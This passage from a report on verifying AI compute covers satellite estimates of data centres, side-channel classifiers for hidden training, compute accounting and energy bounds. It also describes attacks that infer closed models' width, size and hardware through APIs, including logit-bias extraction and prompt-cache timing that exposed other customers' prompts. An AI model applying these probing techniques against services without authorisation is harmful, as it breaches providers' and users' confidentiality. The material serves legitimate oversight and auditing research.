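A finished building may also be empty, so the researchers looked for signs of operation. Many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry dates the first building's start of operation to June 2025, partly because some of its fans had these ghosts. In March 2026 there appeared to be water vapour above its cooling towers. A second building still had a crane over it that month, but by May its fans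 were moving and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August. These signs are good evidence that something inside was producing heat, but they can't establish that every rack was full, since a hall with a few working racks needs cooling too.

To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, a district that includes other data centres. This reduces the estimate for four buildings from 286 MW to about 217 MW, and gives 170 MW for the three already running. The correction is sensible, but Huawei's racks may be fuller or emptier than the district average.

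The researchers then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation, to work out which chips were in the racks. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The same reasoning would give about 149,000 chips in total if every rack were full. Cottier and Bye point out that their count is plausible because it is only 11% of the 910Cs sold by then. This is a loose check, since it only rules out counts larger than the supply, and a count several times higher would also have passed.

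Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so Horinger's chips amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, the top of the interval would still be only about 12%, so the claim that Horinger is far behind is much better supported than the exact figure of 7%. This comparison covers only one Chinese campus, however, and two others in China probably have as much computing power as Horinger or slightly more.

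### Checking what owners announce

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data centre has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the images cannot show what is inside, but argues that they can be used to check owners' claims about construction, and gives two case studies.

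The first is a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it would build 20 halls of 5 MW each, to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end. Very fast work in the 18 days between the image and the announcement might explain the difference, but in August the frame was still only nearing completion, and part of the eastern end had no steel. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists allows. In any case, it had already moved its target for the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

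Companies can overstate their computing power as well as hide it, so investigators need to watch for both. Khazna, for example, claimed more than it had. An investigator who recorded its promised 100 MW as working capacity in late 2025 would have counted chips in a building that was still under construction.

The second case is xAI's original Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published a marked-up image that gave one of the site's substations a capacity of 150 MW. A third substation, visible in later images, was about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This agreed with the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI had asked for another 150 MW and that a substation was under construction to provide it. The cooling equipment was less informative, because Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about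 200 to 500 MW, and the published figure of 300 MW was likely to fall within such a wide range.

Counting worked best on the gas turbines xAI brought in to generate its own power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and an image from October shows 12. Observers could find the discrepancy without modelling because the permit set a number and the turbines were large enough to count. A limit on chips would be much harder to check this way.

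### How much of the world's computing has been located

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) introduced a database of 13 US sites with about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The estimate for 6 November 2026 was 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because both the computing power at the known sites and the total number of chips sold are estimates.

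The rest is unexplained capacity, meaning chips that somebody bought but whose locations are not in the database. This gap is not evidence of concealment, because Epoch AI prioritises large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a great deal of computing power.

Estimates for China are especially uncertain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi reported in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (September 2026) that published estimates of the country's data centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Their own figure, from a building-by-building survey of more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells this kind of data. The figure covers all data centres, so it can't be compared directly with estimates of AI computing.

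### China's unlisted supercomputers

Sometimes an owner says little about a machine but publishes what it has computed. An analyst can then infer the hardware from those results, without knowing where the machine is or how it is cooled.

The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a very large set of equations, but it includes only machines whose results have been submitted. In November 2021 Japan's Fugaku was in first place with 0.44 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). That same month a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on what it called a new Sunway supercomputer. The team reported sustaining 1.2 exaflops on about 42 million processor cores, but China had not entered any such machine in the ranking.

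This is function-to-part inference. A computer cannot sustain 1.2 exaflops unless its peak speed is at least that high, so if the team measured correctly, a machine that fast had to exist. The result is a minimum for the machine's peak speed rather than an estimate of it, because real programs never use a computer's full speed.

The team's figure of 1.2 exaflops doesn't settle whether the machine would have counted as exascale in the Top500 ranking. The figure was for 32-bit numbers, while the ranking's test uses 64-bit numbers, which many processors handle at half the speed. On such a processor, 1.2 exaflops would guarantee only 0.6 by the ranking's standard. The previous generation of Sunway processor ran both formats at the same speed, so the new machine had probably passed an exaflop in both. Analysts also believed that China had a second exascale machine, Tianhe-3, but for that one they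 relied much more on press reports from unnamed sources.

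## Working out what known chips are being used for

Two data centres can have the same chips and use the same amount of electricity while one answers customers' questions and the other trains a model that its owner has told nobody about. Auditors who can get near the chips have two main ways to tell them apart. They can look for patterns in the chips' activity that occur in training but not in inference, or they can add up the work the owner has declared and check whether the chips could have done more.

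### How training differs from inference

Each step of training a language model starts with a forward pass, in which the chip runs a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. The chip then does a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, to work out how each weight contributed to the errors. Finally, it updates the weights. Inference uses only forward passes.

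Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that training is easiest to recognise by its weight update, even though the update takes little time. During the forward and backward passes, the chip mostly multiplies numbers, which takes a lot of power. During the update, it mostly moves data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly dips. The dip recurs at every training step and has no equivalent in inference.

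Average power is a poorer guide. Training takes about three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text, but a power meter doesn't show how much text the chip has processed. Some inference also uses a chip in much the same way as training, especially when the model is processing long prompts. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workloads on an Nvidia H100 for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). In 101 of them (35%), the number of calculations per byte fetched from memory was in the same range as in training. An auditor therefore needs to see how the chip's activity changes over time.

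### Two classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into categories. In 2026 two teams built classifiers that recognise when GPUs, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes, are being used for training. Both used a random forest, in which many decision trees vote on the answer.

| | Rahman and Tajdari (June) | Gargiulo and Kulp (September) |
|---|---|---|
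| Source of readings | the chip's own telemetry | a probe around the power cable |
| What it measures | nine signals, once a second | current, about 10 million times a second |
| Hardware | nine Nvidia GPU models | one Nvidia H200 |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs | 930 traces of five seconds |
| Categories | training or not | training, inference or non-AI work |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% on AI models it had not seen |

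Telemetry is the measurements a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature, memory use and how busy it is. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training from 30 seconds of these readings, and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. When they built it from recordings of eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, its accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out. But the ninth GPU ran many of the same programs as the others, so this is better evidence that the method works on new hardware than on new kinds of work. When they instead held out one ordinary workload at a time, average accuracy was 97.6%.

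A 3.1% false alarm rate is a problem when training is rare. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are secretly training. The classifier would flag about 99 of them, but also about 303 of the other 9,900, so about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. Repeating the test may not help, because a non-training workload that looks like training once will probably look like it again.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded traces from 17 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They ran each model ten times on inference and ten times on each of three kinds of training. Another 250 traces came from 25 programs unrelated to AI models, such as sorting. They got the 97% figure by testing the classifier only on models they had not used to build it. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about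 95% when they kept only one measurement in 256, so an auditor could use a much slower instrument.

These recordings were tidier than ones from a working data centre would be. Each contained a single program running continuously, and every training trace included at least one complete weight update. The inference examples covered only reading text, not generating it. Both teams also found that disguised workloads are harder to detect.

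In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200. One version mistook only 2.4% of prompt reading for training. The other, which was also trained on disguised workloads, labelled all the prompt reading as training, so an auditor relying on it would have accused an honest operator. The test was demanding because Kimpson's language model had only 168 million parameters and the equipment sampled the current far more slowly. But an auditor will rarely have a classifier built on exactly the models and equipment at the site, and nobody could have told from the two versions in advance which would fail.

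Both classifiers count small adjustments to an existing model as training, so even a correct "training" label does not show that anyone is building a new one. It also does not show what the model is learning or whether it will perform well.

### Whose readings to trust

Rahman and Tajdari stress that their results hold only if the telemetry is genuine. The readings reach the auditor through software controlled by whoever runs the machine. This is not a problem for a cloud company checking its customers, since the company runs the machine. But an inspector checking the company would be relying on readings that the company itself controls.

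Chip makers could in principle build in protection against false readings, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that current protection is good enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, their working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets got around the security features of leading companies' chips. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so fixing them might mean replacing millions of accelerators.

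An auditor's own probe avoids this problem because it measures the current directly rather than through the operator's software. To falsify its readings, the operator would have to change what the chip does. But someone has to fit the probe to the machine and make sure nobody tampers with it, probably by being on site continuously. Operators also have a legitimate reason to object, since researchers have used such physical signals to work out the structure of a company's model. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect the sensor's design, take a random sample of the sensors apart, and limit what data can leave the building.

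An auditor could also check the telemetry against an independent meter. Rahman and Tajdari did this with a smart plug on one desktop computer. Across 13 ordinary workloads, each extra watt of reported GPU power corresponded to 0.97 extra watts at the wall. A large departure from that relationship would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove that the readings were false, because other parts of the computer use power too.

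A single meter for the whole site would be easier to guard than thousands of probes. In a large training run, the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when its speed changes. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

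These results come from simulated power data. In the simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the computers' peak power, so the figures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a small training run at a site that mostly does inference. Other equipment that switches on and off at a similar rate can also trigger the detector.

### Comparing chips with recordings of declared work

An auditor who has the owner's declaration can check for activity that doesn't match it, without needing to recognise training. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by an H200 during its declared activities of reading prompts, generating text and idling. A program learned these patterns and flagged anything else. Its data included no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training.

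Kimpson then ran the program as a continuous monitor for a day. It detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during that half hour, when the chip was generating text, but this is too short a period to rule out a rate of several false alarms an hour.

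An alarm from this monitor indicates that the chip is running something undeclared, but not necessarily that it is training a model. The alarm was on almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. It also went off when the chip performed the computations for training but discarded every update, so that no model learned anything. An auditor should therefore follow up an alarm by asking the owner what was running.

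The method depends on good recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged all prompt reading, which made the mistake obvious. Other errors were harder to notice. In one test, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recordings and regularly run some known training to check that the monitor reacts. The recordings should also cover several days, since a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the text generation on other days.

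### Compute accounting

Compute accounting subtracts the work the chips' owner has declared from the work the chips could have done. The difference is unexplained capacity. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips rather than electricity or algorithms, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no physical space.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's use from their allocation logs and billing records, with a formula from earlier work by Heim and colleagues:

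computing used (FLOP) = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s, and an auditor examines 30 days of use, or 2.59 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations. If the company declares 8 × 10²³, then 2.4 × 10²³ operations are unexplained, or 23% of the total. But if utilisation was actually 31%, the declared work accounts for all the chips' operations. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload as an unsolved research problem.

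Counting chip-hours avoids some of this uncertainty. The same company had 720,000 chip-hours available, and its logs should show which job used each chip and when. If 150,000 chip-hours are unassigned in the logs, the auditor can ask whether those chips were idle, under repair or doing something else. Power readings for those hours would help distinguish idle chips from busy ones, because idle chips use much less power.

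The logs come from the company, so they need checking too. Billing records are useful because the customer should have a matching copy, but a company's own projects may not generate any bills. A customer may also rent chips from several companies, in which case no single company's records give the customer's total. The proposal therefore suggests that cloud companies share this information with each other.

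The declared jobs also have to be real. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which auditors would rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. Sensors in the data centre would then show whether the confirmed jobs account for everything the chips did.

### What an energy reading can rule out

An auditor cannot work out how many operations a chip has performed from a power meter alone, because some operations use much more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this variation on the A100, an older Nvidia accelerator. Energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a factor of about 25. Most of the difference came from the number format, and some from the values of the numbers themselves.

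They express the uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared computing that the reading cannot rule out, divided by the most the machine could have done in the same period in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, undeclared work equal to half the machine's capacity could have taken place without the meter revealing it. The calculation begins with where the energy goes:

total energy = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per undeclared operation × undeclared operations) + overhead energy

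The overhead is the energy the machine uses for anything other than computing. The auditor sees only the total energy use, and knows the energy per operation and the overhead only as ranges.

Suppose a machine can do 400 trillion operations in the period, and its owner declares 100 trillion. Each trillion uses between 1 and 2 joules, and the overhead is between 20 and 30 joules. The declared work and overhead could use as much as 2 × 100 + 30 = 230 joules, so the auditor has no grounds to object to a reading of 230. But they may have used as little as 1 × 100 + 20 = 120 joules. The other 110 joules could power up to 110 trillion undeclared operations at 1 joule per trillion, so β is 110 ÷ 400, or about 0.28.

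Time also limits β. The declared work in this example leaves time for another 300 trillion operations, so energy is the tighter limit. If the owner had declared 380 trillion operations, only 20 trillion more would have fit, and β could not exceed 0.05. Substantial undeclared work is therefore much easier to rule out on a machine that is almost fully occupied with confirmed work than on one that is half idle.

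For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated a worst-case β of 1.16, which occurs when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. At that level, the meter alone could not rule out undeclared work greater than the machine's entire capacity in the declared format. This is possible because they measured capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast. Even this result assumes that the meter is accurate and nobody has tampered with it, that the declared work really ran, and that the auditor has confirmed its number format.

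The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it combines the least favourable value of every quantity, and perhaps no real workload has them all at once. But in an experiment, the researchers produced two runs that used the same energy even though one did extra work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity. The true worst case under these assumptions is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is poor.

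Further assumptions bring the figure down. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions above it.

| Added assumption | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| none | 1.16 |
| the auditor reruns the declared work and learns its energy per operation to within 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| undeclared operations use at least as much energy as those in two language-model workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
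| the chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

If β were 0.059, undeclared work equal to only about 6% of capacity could escape detection by the meter. Auditors can't reach that value today. Rerunning the work helps only if they also know the chip's clock speed and where it kept its data in memory, and no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. The assumption about undeclared operations is also hard to justify because it concerns work the auditor hasn't seen. Kimpson and colleagues measured only A100s and took energy readings from the chips' own counters, so the figures could differ for other chips and external meters.

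The calculation uses only the chip's total energy use, not its timing. Even if a meter gives little information about how much computing took place, it could still detect the repeating pattern of power use during training.

### Checking chips at random

Rerunning a job or examining a machine in detail takes too long to do for every chip, but an auditor can learn a lot from a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips is misused and the auditor makes *n* random checks, the probability of finding at least one misused chip is:

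1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of chips is misused, each random check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a properly used chip, and the probability that all *n* checks do is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of chips misused, 300 checks therefore give a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one misused chip. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, so 300 checks are about as effective for 100,000 chips as for 10,000.

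The number of checks an auditor needs depends heavily on the fraction of chips being misused. If only 0.1% are misused, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% is 100 chips, which may be too few to matter for a rule about very large training runs. The auditor should decide how much misuse would matter before choosing the number of checks.

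The formula also assumes that a check always detects misuse. If it detects misuse only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding 1% misuse. With Rahman and Tajdari's classifier as the check, 300 properly used chips would also produce about nine false alarms, so every alarm would need a more thorough follow-up.

The checks have to be random in time as well as place. An owner might use every chip for undeclared work for seven hours in a 30-day month, which is about 1% of the total chip-time. Auditors who made all 300 checks in one afternoon would almost certainly miss it. Spreading the checks randomly over the month would give them the same 95% chance of detecting it as before.

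If all 300 checks find nothing, the odds that 1% of the chips are misused fall to about a twentieth of what they were before the checks. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the owner is innocent.

### Undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: making sure that nobody uses declared chips for undeclared work, and making sure that no undeclared groups of chips exist. Classifiers and compute accounting help only with the first. A classifier needs readings from a chip or site that the auditor already knows about. Accounting begins with a list of chips, and random checks draw from the same list, so they cannot select a chip that is not on it.

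Their report proposes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that record data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer has to cover both tasks, often by different means. In the sensor layer, for example, power meters would monitor declared chips, while inspectors would look for undeclared ones by following chips from the factory to their destination. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because they consider such images less robust than the six layers.

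An owner who wants to break the rules will probably choose the route least likely to be discovered. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the system's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. If auditors had a 95% chance of detecting misuse of declared chips but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared site, the system's overall chance would be about 20%.

Sales records can show that chips are missing from a company's declared list. Suppose a company declares 90,000 chips and 300 random checks of them find nothing wrong, but suppliers' records show that it bought 100,000. The checks provide no information about the other 10,000. The company may have resold them, stored them or installed them somewhere else. To find out which, the auditor would need to trace the deliveries or look for another site from the outside.

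## Inferring the model and hardware behind an API

Someone who uses a model only through an API sees its output, its response time and sometimes the probability of each token. Researchers have used all of these to infer undisclosed details, such as the type of GPU, the model's architecture and its number of parameters.

### Rounding differences between GPUs

Computers round as they calculate because they keep a limited number of digits, so the order of the steps can change the answer. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a calculation that rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 100.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. But adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding that to 100.4 gives 101. Different GPUs, and different software on the same GPU, may add numbers in different orders, so the same model can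 produce slightly different output scores on each.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hardware from these differences. In their white-box tests, the investigator knows which model the API runs and has a copy of it, as when a company sells access to Meta's open-weight Llama. The investigator runs the copy on each type of hardware the company might be using and compares the scores with those from the API. The hardest test had 18 combinations of three Nvidia GPUs, two number formats and three versions of the software for one part of the calculation. From 256 requests, the classifier identified the right combination 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. In tests with only two options, it was always right.

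In the black-box tests, the investigator has no copy of the model and has to train the classifier on other models. The researchers report results up to three times better than guessing, but for identifying the model's number format, not its GPU. For language models, accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper is therefore good evidence that a customer can check the hardware behind an open model, but not that anyone can identify the GPU behind a closed one.

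Even testers with a copy of the model can't detect some hardware differences. Two older Nvidia GPUs with similar designs, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, gave identical results. Scores also change with the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which customers usually can't see or control. If an API's scores don't match those expected from the advertised GPU, the company may have used cheaper hardware, or the server may have been busy.

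### What output scores reveal about a model's width

Before a language model chooses its next token, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last step multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of weights to get one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = output weights × hidden state

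A vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens, but if the width is 4,096, every list of scores depends on only 4,096 numbers. A tiny model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens would produce five scores for each prompt, but every list would be a mixture of the same two patterns. An investigator collecting these scores would find only two independent patterns, however many prompts they tried. For a real model, they can count the patterns with a standard technique called singular value decomposition, and the count gives the width.

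In 2024 two teams, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, used this to find the width of commercial models, including some of OpenAI's. The APIs didn't return the full list of scores, but they let customers raise or lower the score of any token they chose. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this was enough. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50% and the investigator wants to know the probability of another. Lowering that token's score by 1 multiplies its weight by about 0.37, and all the others become more likely to make up the difference. If the top token rises to 53.4%, the lowered token must have started at about 10%. Repeating this for every token gives the whole list.

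Most commercial providers have since removed this feature, and their APIs show at most the probability of the token the model chose. Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision to use only that probability and the response time. It sends strange prompts made of, for example, emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, because a model trained on nothing like them will spread its probability over many tokens. It sends each prompt up to a million times and records the probability of every token that comes up. It then keeps a set of tokens that all came up for the same large group of prompts, so that it can count independent patterns in a table of probabilities with no gaps.

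To estimate the number of layers, NightVision sends very long prompts and asks for very short answers, so that the model spends nearly all its time reading. The researchers model the response time as:

response time ≈ β × layers × width × (prompt length)² + α

They find α and β by timing open models. If the model has a standard design with the same proportions as Meta's Llama 3 8B, its size follows from its width and number of layers:

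parameters ≈ 2 × vocabulary × width + 13 × layers × width²

For a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000, this gives 8.0 billion parameters, which is correct for the Llama model.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average, even when it was given the correct width. When it used its own width estimate, the average error in size was about 65%.

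The largest of these models had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest commercial models are likely to have. The timing is also hard to interpret when the hardware is unknown, because a slow chip and a deep model both increase the response time. NightVision typically needs about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million, and its largest runs need billions of requests, which a provider would probably notice. The width estimate would be impossible if the API returned no probabilities.

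### Timing and cached prompts

Many servers save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them if another prompt starts the same way. This prompt caching makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this speed-up at 17 providers in September and October 2024.

The researchers sent each API prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no one else would have sent. To test for caching, they sent a prompt between one and 25 times, then sent another that shared its first 95%. They collected 250 response times from this procedure and 250 from new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large had less than about a one in 100 million chance of occurring without caching. They then sent the first prompt from one account and the second from another to find out whether customers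 shared a cache.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers, and seven of those shared the cache among all customers. Someone who guessed a prompt could in principle find out whether another customer had recently sent it, although the researchers could not reconstruct prompts they didn't already know. They informed the providers, and at least five made changes, so these results are not evidence of what the companies do now.

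The audit's positive results are reliable. It found that caches for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models were shared within an organisation but not between organisations, as the companies' documentation said. But it missed caching at DeepSeek, whose API reported that it was reusing saved calculations even though response times showed no difference. Other providers where the audit found no caching may therefore also have been caching prompts.

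The audit also produced evidence about the architecture of text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI had not disclosed. This OpenAI model turns a text into a list of numbers that software can use to find similar texts. In an encoder, each token's calculation depends on the whole text, so changing the end of a prompt changes the calculations for its beginning. In a decoder, each token's calculation depends only on the tokens before it, so the server can reuse the calculations for a beginning that two prompts share. Gu and colleagues found that the model responded faster when two prompts began the same way but ended differently, and concluded that it was a decoder.

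This is function-to-part inference. The researchers ruled out the most obvious alternative, that the server was returning a saved answer for any prompt that looked similar, by showing that the embedding changed when they changed the end of the prompt. The conclusion still assumes that the model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which is very likely. Testing a chat model cost less than $9, but the researchers could answer only a narrow question about its design and learned nothing about its size.

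An observer can also combine timing and rounding. When the OpenAI model answered from its cache, the embedding differed very slightly from the usual one, perhaps because the server stored the cached calculations less precisely. Some unusually slow answers differed in another way, and Gu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a different type of GPU may have produced them.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

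People often estimate a closed model's size from its API's speed and price. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two or more, because speed and price also depend on the hardware and how the company uses it. Li instead estimates size from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly.

Better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, so a small new model may do as well on a reasoning test as a much larger old one. But reasoning can't produce the year an obscure journal was founded. The model has to store that fact in its weights, and experiments suggest it can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li also found that among open models of the same size, newer ones did not have significantly more factual knowledge than older ones.

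The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many of the harder ones ask when an institution was founded, or ask the model to name a computer scientist's field and one of their works. Li ran the test on open models whose sizes are known, then fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a × log₁₀(number of parameters) + b

Li estimates the size of a closed model by measuring its accuracy and reading the size off a line relating accuracy to size. In the current version of the paper, a tenfold increase in size adds only about 16 percentage points of accuracy, so the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the score. One extra percentage point raises the estimated size by about 16%, and five points roughly double it.

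### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper, released in April 2026, fitted the line to 89 open models and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9 trillion parameters. This was more than five times the size of the largest of those models, so the estimate relied on the line staying straight well beyond the data.

Two researchers then reran the published code and found that it did not match the paper. The test penalized each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a tier. The paper said these negative scores counted, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which often get hard questions wrong.

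Raising the scores of small models flattens the line relating score to size, so a high score implies a larger model. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters scores 10% and one with 1 trillion scores 60%. The line rises by 25 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a score of 75% implies about 4 trillion parameters. If the small model scored 30% instead, the line would rise by only 15 points for each tenfold increase, and a score of 75% would imply 10 trillion.

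The two researchers also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, many of them about people who share a name with another researcher. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. Most of the drop came from correcting the scoring, which alone gave 1.9 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size. Their corrected line fitted the open models less well than the original.

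The author largely agreed, and published estimates for a dozen combinations of scoring rules and open models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The author concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and acknowledged releasing the paper too early. Choosing the rule that best fitted the open models would not have solved the problem, because several fitted about equally well and gave estimates between 3.1 and 8.8 trillion.

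The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers, leaves out 89 questions and uses 93 open models.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 8.8 trillion | 2.9–26.5 trillion |
| The two researchers' correction | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Removing the penalty avoids the problem with negative scores, but it puts cautious models at a disadvantage because answering "I don't know" now scores no better than a wrong guess and worse than a correct one. Li estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8, all without extended reasoning. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models. This is plausible, and it would mean that more frequent refusals can lower a model's estimated size about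 fivefold even if its actual size is unchanged.

The errors can also be large for models whose size is known. When Li left each open model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. But the method put Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at about 490 billion. Only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters. On this evidence, GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from a few hundred billion to well over 10 trillion parameters.

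### Lower bounds from famous texts

An investigator may be able to make a stronger case for a model's minimum size than for its exact size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models remember 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each model receives a fragment of four to 24 tokens and predicts the next word. Almost every developer trains on these texts, so differences in their recall should depend mainly on how much each model can store.

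Nikolić derives two lower bounds on a closed model's size from the results and uses the higher one. For the first, he fits a curve to 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token. When he left each model out in turn, the curve always estimated its size within a factor of two, so he halves the curve's estimate for the closed model. For the second, he compares the closed model with each of the 19 open ones. If it remembers the texts significantly better than a model with 111 billion parameters, he concludes that it has at least 111 billion.

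He tested the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models. The bound was always below the true size, but often far below it.

| Open model | True size | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 111 billion |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 billion | 111 billion |

These bounds can be wrong. Before halving, the curve's estimate for WizardLM-2 was 302 billion parameters, well above its true size. When the test indicated that one open model was larger than another, it was wrong about one time in ten. A developer could also push a model's bound too high by training it unusually heavily on famous texts. Training the model not to recite them would only make the bound less informative.

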